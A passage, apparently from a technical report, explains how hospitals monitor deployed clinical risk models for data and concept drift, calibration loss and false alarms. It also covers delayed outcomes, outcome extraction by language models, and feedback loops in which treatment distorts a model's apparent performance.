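Input monitoring has also worked in routine care. Noori and colleagues describe a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that estimates the risk of hospital admission over the next year and helps nurses decide which patients with chronic conditions to contact first. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in one of the model's 48 inputs, the patient's latest result for LDH, an enzyme that rises when tissue is damaged. Investigators traced the shift to a new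 test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted that March. It grew as more patients were tested with the new kit. Patients scored just after the switch would not have complete outcomes until March 2024, so an accuracy check would have come much later.

Clalit then calculated the effect of leaving the values uncorrected. After 18 months, the predicted risk would have been off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%. These errors are small for a tool that sets the order of nurses' calls, but the same fault in a more important input could have done more damage.

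### Alarms about harmless shifts

The Clalit alarm correctly detected a shift in the data, but the shift had little effect on predictions. Such alarms are common because the tests described so far measure whether the data have changed, and many changes are harmless. With enough patients, a test will also detect differences too small to matter.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose monitoring disagreement between models. Their software generates many variants of the deployed model that are all consistent with the original data. The variants mostly make the same predictions for familiar kinds of patients but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. Before launch, the method takes repeated samples of ordinary patients and records how often the most divergent variant's predictions differ from the deployed model's. After launch,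 it raises an alarm only if disagreement exceeds nearly all of these baseline values. A shift towards patients for whom the variants agree therefore causes no alarm. The researchers tested the method on several datasets, including hospital records used to predict death within 14 days, and report few false alarms when a shift did not harm performance.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) ties the alarm directly to harm, so it should sound only when the model's average error since monitoring began exceeds the original error by a tolerance set in advance. Averaging over the whole period delays detection. If the error rate is 10% for two years and then doubles, the overall average takes another six months to rise by two percentage points. A hospital would notice the change sooner if it also averaged recent months separately.

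Dolin and colleagues suggest working in stages. Staff first test for a shift in the data. If they find one, they test whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, and then which patients it affects. The second stage needs outcomes, but Kore and colleagues point out that a hospital can use an input alarm to decide when to pay experts to label a new sample. Labelling only after an alarm saves money, but it is safe only for changes that the first stage can detect.

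### Concept drift with unchanged inputs

Suppose better aftercare halves deaths after heart surgery while the mix of patients stays the same. The predicted risks are then about twice the true ones. But apart from chance variation, the PSI, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap and the MMD are all zero, no classifier can distinguish the new records from the old, and the alert rate is steady.

Dolin and colleagues reserve the term "concept drift" for this case. Their test for it compares inputs and outcomes together, so it can't be run until the outcomes are known. Checking whether models disagree does not solve the problem either, because all the variants learned from the old data and can give the same outdated answer.

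A change in care often affects the inputs, for example through a new drug or a different pattern of tests, so input monitoring may detect it indirectly. However, a lack of alarms is not evidence that the predicted risks are correct.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods estimate a model's current accuracy directly, and the simplest uses the predicted risks. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, with an average predicted risk of 30%, and gives the other 900 an average of 2%. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 flagged patients and 18 unflagged ones will have the outcome. The estimated PPV is therefore 30%, and the estimated sensitivity is 30 out of 48, or 63%.

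This calculation depends entirely on calibration, which is often the first thing to fail, as earlier sections showed. If better care halves everyone's true risk, the true PPV falls to 15% while the estimate stays at 30%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially when some diagnoses are rare, so its tool for images adjusts confidence separately for each diagnosis before estimating accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds the predictions of a second, more general model, because a shift can amplify the first model's biases. Neither adjustment can detect a change in what the inputs imply about outcomes since outcomes were last recorded.

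*Importance weighting* estimates a model's accuracy on new patients by using old patients whose outcomes are known and giving more weight to those who resemble the new ones. In the age example, the youngest patients get a weight of 40/50, or 0.8, the middle band 1, and the oldest 30/20, or 1.5. If the model was right for 95%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three bands, its overall accuracy was 90.5% with the old mix and should be 89% with the new one. Real applications weight patients on many inputs at once. The method fails if the old data contain nobody like the new patients, as happened with the first COVID-19 cases.

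*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the common assumption of such methods, that P(y|X) has not changed. They can therefore estimate the effect of covariate drift but not of concept drift. They also need reliable inputs. If a laboratory changes its units, the weights will adjust for a change in patients that never happened.

The old outcomes may also be incomplete. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines US intensive care data in which an outcome, such as a raised troponin level, is known only if a doctor ordered the test. Patients with a result are probably sicker than those without one. The paper finds that an estimate can mislead if it corrects only for the change in patients or only for which patients were tested.

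Choosing between models may be easier than estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls estimating performance without outcomes an open problem, and instead ranks six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital. In its best result, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true order, meaning that only one neighbouring pair of models was swapped. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model was accurate enough to use on patients.

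## Measuring accuracy once outcomes are known

Once outcomes arrive, staff can compare them with the predictions. This is the only dependable way to find concept drift when a model's inputs look normal. Suppose a model scored 1,000 patients last month. Their predicted risks add up to 50, which is the expected number of events, but 65 occurred. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is 65/50, or 1.3.

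To judge whether chance could explain the 15 extra events, staff divide them by the standard deviation (SD), the typical size of random variation. The SD of the number of events is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) over all patients, where p is each patient's predicted risk. If every patient had a predicted risk of 5%, the SD would be √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9 events, and the month's count would be about 2.2 SDs above the expected number. If the model were correct, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 3% of months.

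Staff need the O:E to judge the size of an error, because the number of SDs only helps them judge whether chance could explain it. In a health system with 100,000 patients and 5,000 expected events, 5,150 observed events would also be 2.2 SDs high, but the O:E would be only 1.03.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | Calculation | Ideal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E | Observed events ÷ sum of predicted risks | 1 | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
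| Calibration intercept | a, where log odds of outcome = a + log odds of predicted risk | 0 | The same |
| Calibration slope | b, where log odds of outcome = a + b × log odds of predicted risk | 1 | An equal shift in everyone's odds |
| Integrated calibration index | Average absolute gap between each predicted risk and the observed rate at that risk | 0 | The direction of errors, and large errors in a few patients |
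| Sensitivity | True alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed cases) | 100% | A rise in false alerts |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | True alerts ÷ all alerts | 100% | A rise in missed cases |

In the example, the observed odds are about 1.32 times the predicted odds, and the intercept is the natural logarithm of 1.32, which is 0.28. A positive intercept means the model underestimates risk, and a negative one means it overestimates risk.

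Now suppose the model gives 900 patients a risk of 2% and 100 patients a risk of 32%, so the expected number of events is 18 in the large group and 32 in the small one. If 34 and 16 occur, the total is still 50. The O:E is 1 and the intercept is 0, although the high-risk patients' predictions are twice what they should be. The slope, at only about 0.5, shows the problem. Davis and colleagues also warn that O:E is a crude measure that can conceal drift in the range of risks where decisions are made.

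Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model that estimates the risk of blocked heart arteries. Researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the data used to build the model (31%), so a hospital might have expected the predicted risks to be too low.

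A model can be poorly calibrated even with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, because its predictions may be too high at some levels of risk and too low at others. A flexible calibration curve shows these errors by fitting a smooth line through the outcomes, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. The integrated calibration index averages the distance between that line and perfect agreement over all patients. In the example with two risk groups, the index is only 3.2 percentage points, even though the model predicted a 32% risk for 100 people whose risk was 16%. The index is also never negative, so random variation pushes it above zero in small samples.

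Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. With fewer, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope. They advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a common check that groups patients by risk, because its p-value does not show the kind or size of the error.

### Testing for a fall in sensitivity or PPV

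Sensitivity and PPV are comparable from month to month only if the threshold and the counting rules stay the same. Dolin and colleagues propose two tests. The first checks whether performance has fallen from its launch value, M₀, to its current value, M₁, by more than a tolerance τ (M₀ − M₁ > τ). The second checks whether M₁ is below a fixed minimum. The fixed minimum also protects against a series of small declines, each within tolerance, that the first test would miss if the team reset the baseline after each one.

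Suppose sensitivity was 80% at launch, the tolerance is five points, and the model now detects 72 of 100 cases. The eight-point fall exceeds the tolerance by three points, but the standard error of the new figure is 4.5 points, so the test does not flag the decline. Dolin and colleagues describe this test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance. But as they wrote it, the test treats performance as acceptable until the data show otherwise, and a small hospital may always have too little data to show that.

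A hospital that wants proof of safety has to reverse the test and require evidence that sensitivity has fallen by less than five percentage points. This would take about 175 cases even if sensitivity were still exactly 80%.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A *control chart* plots a measure over time with limits on either side of its normal value. The limits are μ₀ ± Lσ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the measure's mean and SD while the model works properly, and L is usually 3. With 50 expected events and an SD of 6.9, the limits are about 29 and 71 events, so the month with 65 events would not raise an alarm.

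The chart judges each month separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting change. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess from month to month:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ₀) − k)

Here xₜ is this month's value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit h. A second sum, with (μ₀ − xₜ) in place of (xₜ − μ₀), detects a decrease. All quantities in the table are in SDs, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

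| Month | Events (50 expected) | SDs above expected | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 1.16 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 57 | 1.02 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 59 | 1.31 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 61 | 1.60 | 4.4 (alarm) |

No single month comes near 71 events, but by the sixth the sum has passed 4.

CUSUM charts can also update after each patient. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, compare two explanations of every outcome: that the predicted risk p was correct, or that the true risk was

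g(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The logarithm of δ corresponds to the calibration intercept and γ to the slope. Users choose the values of δ and γ that they most want to detect. For each patient, the chart adds the logarithm of a ratio: the likelihood of the patient's outcome if the risk had changed by δ and γ, divided by its likelihood if the predicted risk were correct. A chart set to detect doubled odds (δ = 2, γ = 1) compares a predicted risk of 5% with a risk of 9.5%, so an event adds ln(9.5/5), or 0.64, and a patient without an event subtracts 0.05. An event in a patient with a predicted risk of 50% adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising.

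To set the alarm limit, the software simulates thousands of sets of outcomes that agree with the predictions and finds the value that only a small share of them exceed. In the team's tests that share was 0.5% per check, and false alarms came after 205 to 234 checks on average. When the true odds were double the predicted ones, the chart took an average of 37 checks, with one case each, to raise an alarm. Detection is likely to be slower in hospitals, because the simulated risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each outcome carries much less information when most patients have a risk near 5%.

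### Adwin and a continuously updated calibration curve

Both kinds of chart need a baseline and a choice of what to look for. *Adwin*, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values, tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the averages of the two parts. It signals drift if they differ by more than

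ε = √( (1/2m) × ln(4n/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, and n is their total. Here δ has a different meaning and is the accepted chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, Adwin discards older values, so the window shrinks when the data change and grows while they are stable. A smaller δ makes the method less sensitive. *Driftage*, a software framework for detecting drift, tunes δ separately for each data stream.

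*A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* describes Adwin as a comparison of error rates, but a team can apply it to calibration instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a calibration curve, a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted risk.
2. When a patient's outcome arrives, adjust the curve slightly towards it. In the simplest version, each coefficient changes by η × (y − c) × z, where y is the outcome (1 or 0), c is the curve's estimate for this patient, z is the term that the coefficient multiplies, and η is a small step size.
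3. Record the absolute gap between the predicted risk and the updated curve.
4. Pass that gap to Adwin, which raises an alarm if recent gaps are larger on average than earlier ones.

After an alarm, the cases left in the window are candidates for recalibrating the model, because in simulations most of them dated from after the drift began. The method can monitor any type of model, since it uses only the model's predictions and their outcomes. Franck and colleagues write that it works only for logistic regression models, but the logistic regression in the method is the calibration curve, not the model being monitored.

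With 1,000 cases in each part of the window and δ at 5%, ADWIN's basic formula detects a change only if the average gap shifts by about 11 percentage points, which is hardly possible for a model that gives most patients a risk of about 5%. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a version that accounts for how much the values vary. If the gaps have an SD of two percentage points, that version needs a shift of only about two points.

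### Repeated checks and false alarms

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a sound model checked monthly has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. With weekly checks, the chance is 93%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap, because any ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm if staff repeat it for long enough. Adwin has the same problem, because its guarantee covers a single window and the number of comparisons keeps growing as the stream gets longer.

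One remedy is to divide the 5% among the twelve checks, about 0.4% each. It would then take about 70 events in a month to trigger an alarm, so the month with 65 would not trigger one. This requires a fixed number of checks, however, and monitoring of a deployed model has no planned end. Clinical trials have long used methods that allow interim looks at the data, but *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) finds them hard to apply to open-ended monitoring. The paper proposes limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving period, such as the past year, and uses simulation to set the alarm limit accordingly.

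Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor models with tests that have explicit guarantees about error rates, although they accept control charts and CUSUM charts as practical tools. For hospitals that track many measures or patient groups at once, they point to methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, and to methods based on *e-values*. Their own tests compare one sample from before launch with one from after it, so a hospital that wanted to test every month would need a sequential version.

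An e-value is like the payout from a fair bet that the model has changed. Suppose someone bets one unit that the true odds are 1.3 times the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 5% would then have a true risk of 6.4%. An event multiplies the stake by 6.4/5, or 1.28, and a patient without an event multiplies it by 93.6/95, or 0.985. If the predictions are correct, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 1/α to at most α, however often anyone checks it. An alarm limit of 20 therefore keeps the lifetime false alarm risk to at most 5%.

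After the month with 65 events, the stake would be about 9, too low for an alarm. A second month like it would raise it to about 76. The guarantee thus delays the alarm by up to a month compared with a single test at the 5% level.

Franck and colleagues' CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these multipliers. Because the CUSUM never drops below zero, it can pick up a new change quickly at any time, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. The stake has no such floor, so years of good calibration can shrink it almost to nothing, and a later change then takes a long time to detect. Farran solves this by spreading the stake over bets that start at every possible date.

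Farran's test looks for a change in calibration, so it cannot detect poor calibration that was present from the start. On simulated data it detected changes about as often as the best of seven existing detectors, but took much longer when the change affected only some kinds of case. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies similar mathematics to the calibration slope of credit models. It takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether they occurred among the borrowers the model rated as riskier. In a hospital, such a test would not raise an alarm merely because winter had increased every patient's odds of death by the same factor.

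### Speed of detection against false alarms

Any alarm rule can detect changes sooner if staff accept more false alarms. The table gives standard quality-control figures for charts that detect both increases and decreases, assuming that the monthly counts are normally distributed.

| Rule | Months between false alarms | Months to detect a 1 SD rise (57 events) | Months to detect a 3 SD rise (71 events) |
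|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, limits at 2 SDs | 22 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Control chart, limits at 3 SDs | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

For small changes, the CUSUM with the higher limit is better than the 3 SD control chart on both counts. The control chart detects large changes slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

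A hospital can choose between the CUSUM limits by weighing earlier detection against more false alarms. The lower limit finds a 1 SD rise two months sooner, during which about 14 more patients would have had an event that the model did not predict. But a hospital with 50 models would investigate a false alarm about every three months instead of every nine. If an investigation takes a day and the model guides urgent treatment, the lower limit is clearly better.

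*One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) recommends controlling false alarms first, because no method can detect every drift and the mildest ones usually do little harm. That is reasonable for the industrial systems the paper mainly discusses. But in a hospital, a mild drift in a model that screens thousands of patients can still harm several.

The length of the monitoring window involves the same compromise. A short window reveals changes sooner but contains few events. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients after calculating how many the models needed.

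### Late, missing and redefined outcomes

Checking a model that predicts readmission within 30 days requires 30 days of follow-up for every patient. Suppose a hospital discharges patients evenly through a month and counts readmissions on the last day. If readmissions are spread evenly over the 30 days after discharge, only half of them will have happened by then, and a perfectly calibrated model will have an observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) of 0.5. Staff should either wait until the follow-up period has ended for every patient in the group or compare the count with the number of readmissions expected by that date.

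When outcomes take a long time to arrive, Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as billing codes, laboratory results or an earlier outcome, for instance readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They caution that a substitute can become less reliable over time. Staff should therefore check whether it still agrees with the full outcomes once those arrive.

Some outcomes take so long to appear that checking predictions against them cannot give a timely warning. *Temporal Drift in Action* (2026) tested ways to detect drift in a model that predicts the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, using records from Bradford, England, and monthly checks from 2008 to 2015. Recalibrating whenever performance crossed a set limit gave the most accurate and stable predictions, while recalibrating at fixed intervals was reasonably accurate and easier to plan. But the ten-year period for a prediction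 made in 2015 did not end until 2025, so a clinic could not have used the complete outcome at the time. The paper suggests that methods that do not need long-term outcomes may be more practical in such cases.

Missing outcomes can hide a model's error. At Vanderbilt, Davis and colleagues could count only readmissions to their own hospital. If a model predicts 50 readmissions and 65 patients are readmitted, but a fifth of them go to other hospitals, the original hospital records only 52, and the O:E ratio appears to be 1.04 instead of 1.3. Insurance claims or a regional record exchange can supply the missing cases. A hospital with neither should at least check whether the share of patients who go elsewhere is changing, because such a change would look like drift.

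A new definition of the outcome can also change every measure suddenly. If a broader code for sepsis takes effect and 12 of the 65 cases qualify only under the new code, the O:E under the old definition is 53/50, or 1.06. Staff can apply both definitions to the same patients for a few months, mark the date of the change on the chart and restart the cumulative sum from a new baseline. The O:E falls when staff act on a prediction and prevent the outcome (see the next section).

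Rare outcomes make every method slower. If a model expects five events a month, chance alone will produce ten or more about once every 31 months, so a doubled O:E in a single month is weak evidence that the model has become less accurate. Collecting the 200 events suggested for a calibration curve would take more than three years. Staff can use a chart that updates with every case, pool data with other hospitals, or track a related but more common outcome, such as suicide attempts alongside deaths. A later section discusses small patient groups within a hospital, which have the same shortage of events.

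### Extracting outcomes with language models

Many outcomes exist only in written reports, and most hospitals don't have time to read thousands of them. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tested whether language models could read them instead. A commercial tool from Viz.ai had checked 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals for bleeding inside the skull and flagged about 5% of them. Nine language models then read the radiologist's conclusion for each scan and recorded whether it reported a bleed.

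Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports and excluded 236 (14%) as too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the other 1,490, the best model overall, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, found 85% of the reported bleeds. Of the reports it marked as positive, 78% did describe a bleed, and its specificity was 72%. A common error was counting bleeding in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

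These figures understate accuracy on ordinary reports, because the sample was mainly cases where the language models and the Viz.ai tool disagreed. Flanders and colleagues also describe a study by Rohren and colleagues, in which GPT-4o missed only one bleed in 200 reports. All 200 came from scans that the detection tool had flagged, so the study provides little evidence about bleeds that the tool missed. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes, but they cannot recover information that a radiologist left out of the report.

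The tool's measured performance also depended on which language models supplied the outcomes. Its Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.52 against GPT-4o's readings of the reports and 0.57 against the majority reading of all nine models. Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one. A group may well make fewer random errors, but closer agreement with the tool does not prove that, because the tool also makes mistakes. The radiologists had also seen the tool's results before writing their reports, which probably increased the agreement.

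Even a very accurate reader can create the appearance of drift when the outcome is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and a language model reads reports with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It will find 47.5 of the real bleeds on average and add 19 false ones, for a total of 66.5. A perfectly calibrated risk score would then appear to have an O:E of 1.33. If staff know the reader's error rates, they can correct the count:

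true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0665 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.93, or 5%, which is the true rate. The error rates can change with a new version of the language model or a new style of report, so a hospital should keep the version fixed and have people read a random sample of reports in every monitoring period.

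## When treatment changes the outcome the model predicted

Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 hospital patients a 30% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Without the model's alerts, about 300 of them would develop it. Staff respond to the alerts with fluids and drugs that halve the risk, so only about 150 do. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is therefore 0.5, which makes the model look badly wrong even though it correctly predicted the risk without the alerts.

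Recalibrating the model to the new data, the obvious repair, could then harm patients. Their predicted risk would fall to 15%. If the decision threshold is 20%, the alerts would stop and staff might stop giving the early treatment, in which case about 300 patients would again develop shock. At the next check, the O:E would be 2, the hospital would raise the scores, and the cycle would repeat.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success* that a model appears to deteriorate faster the more effective it and its treatments are. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response.

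### How far a sound model can appear to decline

The earlier sepsis example shows the effect on other measures. Suppose the model now predicts septic shock, with the same numbers as before, and treatment prevents half of the cases it flags.

| Per 10,000 patients | No one acts on alerts | Treatment prevents half of flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 1,700 flagged patients | 800 | 400 |
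| Cases among the 8,300 unflagged patients | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 47% | 24% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the outcome. It does not change here because the alerts did not affect those patients' care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that this holds generally if a model influences care only through its alerts. A hospital can therefore keep counting cases among unflagged patients, since successful treatment of flagged patients cannot explain a rise. The condition fails if a low score reassures staff into watching a patient less closely.

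Ansari and colleagues also repeat a simulation they first published with Singh in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They took a published hospital model and its patient records and changed the records as if staff had acted on the alerts. Each flagged patient who had not received treatment received it with a set probability. If that patient had gone on to have the adverse outcome, the treatment prevented it with another set probability.

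As both probabilities approached 100%, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 means the model ranks patients in the wrong order more often than not. The ranking reversed because treatment had prevented nearly all the events among high-scoring patients but not those among low-scoring ones. No real treatment works every time, so 0.24 is more extreme than a hospital should expect to see. The important finding is that the AUC fell, because a hospital that trusted it might abandon a model that was saving lives.

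### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Retraining can damage a model's ranking of patients as well as its calibration. Suppose the hospital has another 1,000 patients with a 15% risk, whom staff do not treat because their risk is below the 20% threshold. About 150 of them develop shock, the same number as in the treated group with a 30% risk. A model trained on these records, without information about treatment, would predict the same risk for both groups. Davis and colleagues warn that such updates can remove useful signals from a model.

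Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises three scenarios:

| Scenario | Simulated loss |
|---|---|
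| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The second scenario matters even to a hospital that never retrains its models. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the records understate the danger of the early signs. The team that builds the mortality model from those records may not know that an older model has altered them. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that the researchers advise health systems to track every patient whose care a prediction has affected, and to simulate a model's updating strategy at each site before using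 it.

These losses depend on how often the simulated clinicians acted and how well the treatment worked, so they are not estimates of losses in real hospitals. But developers do update real models on data of this kind. T-MACS, a tool used across Greater Manchester, estimates the probability that a patient with chest pain has a serious heart problem. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, planned to update it with about 14,000 episodes in which it had guided care. They acknowledge that using the tool changes how its inputs relate to outcomes, but none of the updating methods in their plan adjusts for treatment.

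The danger is probably smaller for T-MACS than for a model that predicts shock. T-MACS mainly detects heart attacks that have already begun, and treatment cannot change the diagnosis. A model that predicts an event hours or weeks ahead gives staff much more opportunity to prevent it. The plan for T-MACS also relied on every patient having two troponin tests, regardless of the tool's result.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

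A prediction of a poor outcome can also lead to less care, which makes the poor outcome more likely. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if ECMO has improved in the meantime, the records contain no evidence of the improvement, because no such patient has received ECMO.

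A model can become better at ranking patients by risk while this harm occurs. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it helps most.

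Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 300 patients with slow-growing tumours and 200 with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Under the new policy, 300 and 100 survive, so 100 more patients die. The AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

Checking calibration would have given a warning in this case. The model predicted 500 deaths and 600 occurred, giving an O:E ratio of 1.2, whereas successful treatment in the septic shock example pushed the ratio below 1. But retraining the model on the new deaths would remove the warning, as in the ECMO example.

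van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. The answer depends on whom the hospital treats because of the model and whom it treated before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
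| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. The table assumes a single yes-or-no input, a single treatment and an unchanged mix of patients. It also assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, which is rarely true. The table is better used as a reminder that a high AUC does not prove a model is safe than as a test for harm.

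The same paper proves that, in this simple setting, if a model is well calibrated both before launch and while it guides treatment, then either treatment has not changed or the change has not affected outcomes. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. It could still help a patient plan, and in a real hospital a small benefit could be hard to distinguish from chance variation. But if a model is supposed to prompt effective treatment and its calibration stays the same, the hospital should check whether anyone is acting on it.

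A prediction can even make itself come true without changing the patient's health. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient whom a model has labelled as likely to return.

The evidence for all these effects comes mainly from mathematics and simulation. Results from live models, such as the apparent fall in the observed-to-expected ratio of Vanderbilt's readmission model, are harder to interpret.

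### Ways to separate treatment from model failure

To judge the model, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without the model's alerts. Three main methods can estimate this, and a fourth helps to interpret the result.

| Method | What must be true | Main cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold alerts from a random group | Alerts for other patients do not change this group's care | Preventable events, and time to collect enough cases | Some patients go without a useful warning |
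| Model the untreated risk | The data include all important reasons for treatment | Detailed records and specialist analysis | A wrong estimate could lead staff to withhold treatment |
| Use data from before launch or from sites without alerts | Nothing else important differs between the periods or sites | Low, if the data exist | Patients at the comparison sites may need the alerts too |
| Track whether staff act on alerts | The log reflects the care patients received | Extra recording | Managers could use the log to police staff |

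Suppose the hospital in the septic shock example hides the alerts for a random 10% of its 10,000 patients. This group would have about 100 cases, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. The model would flag 80 of the cases, and treatment would have prevented half of those, so hiding the alerts would lead to about 40 extra cases of septic shock.

Ansari and colleagues object to withholding alerts once they have become part of normal care. The objection is much weaker at launch, when nobody knows whether the alerts help, so a hospital that plans to randomise should do so then. It can also get some of the same information by first running the model without showing clinicians the alerts, which doesn't take an alert away from anyone.

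A *cluster-randomised trial* gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians, wards or hospitals and not to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best way to show that a model is safe to use, because it measures whether patients do better. An accurate model can still fail this test if staff ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. These trials are better suited to deciding whether to adopt a model than to monitoring it routinely.

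Hospitals can also randomise the treatment itself, with odds that favour what the model recommends. Feng and colleagues examine this for a readmission model that helps clinicians decide whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. If each flagged patient has a 90% chance of an appointment, the analysis counts each flagged patient without one ten times, to represent all those who got one. In their simulations, randomising led to earlier detection when the model's performance declined for patients with appointments, which were less common without randomisation, but later detection when it declined for patients without them.

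In the same simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients, but one of the slowest in some other cases. The most sensitive method that accounted for its effect looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, and it worked about as well without randomisation. But this method needs a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without the appointment, and an ordinary risk score gives only one risk.

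### Estimating the risk without treatment

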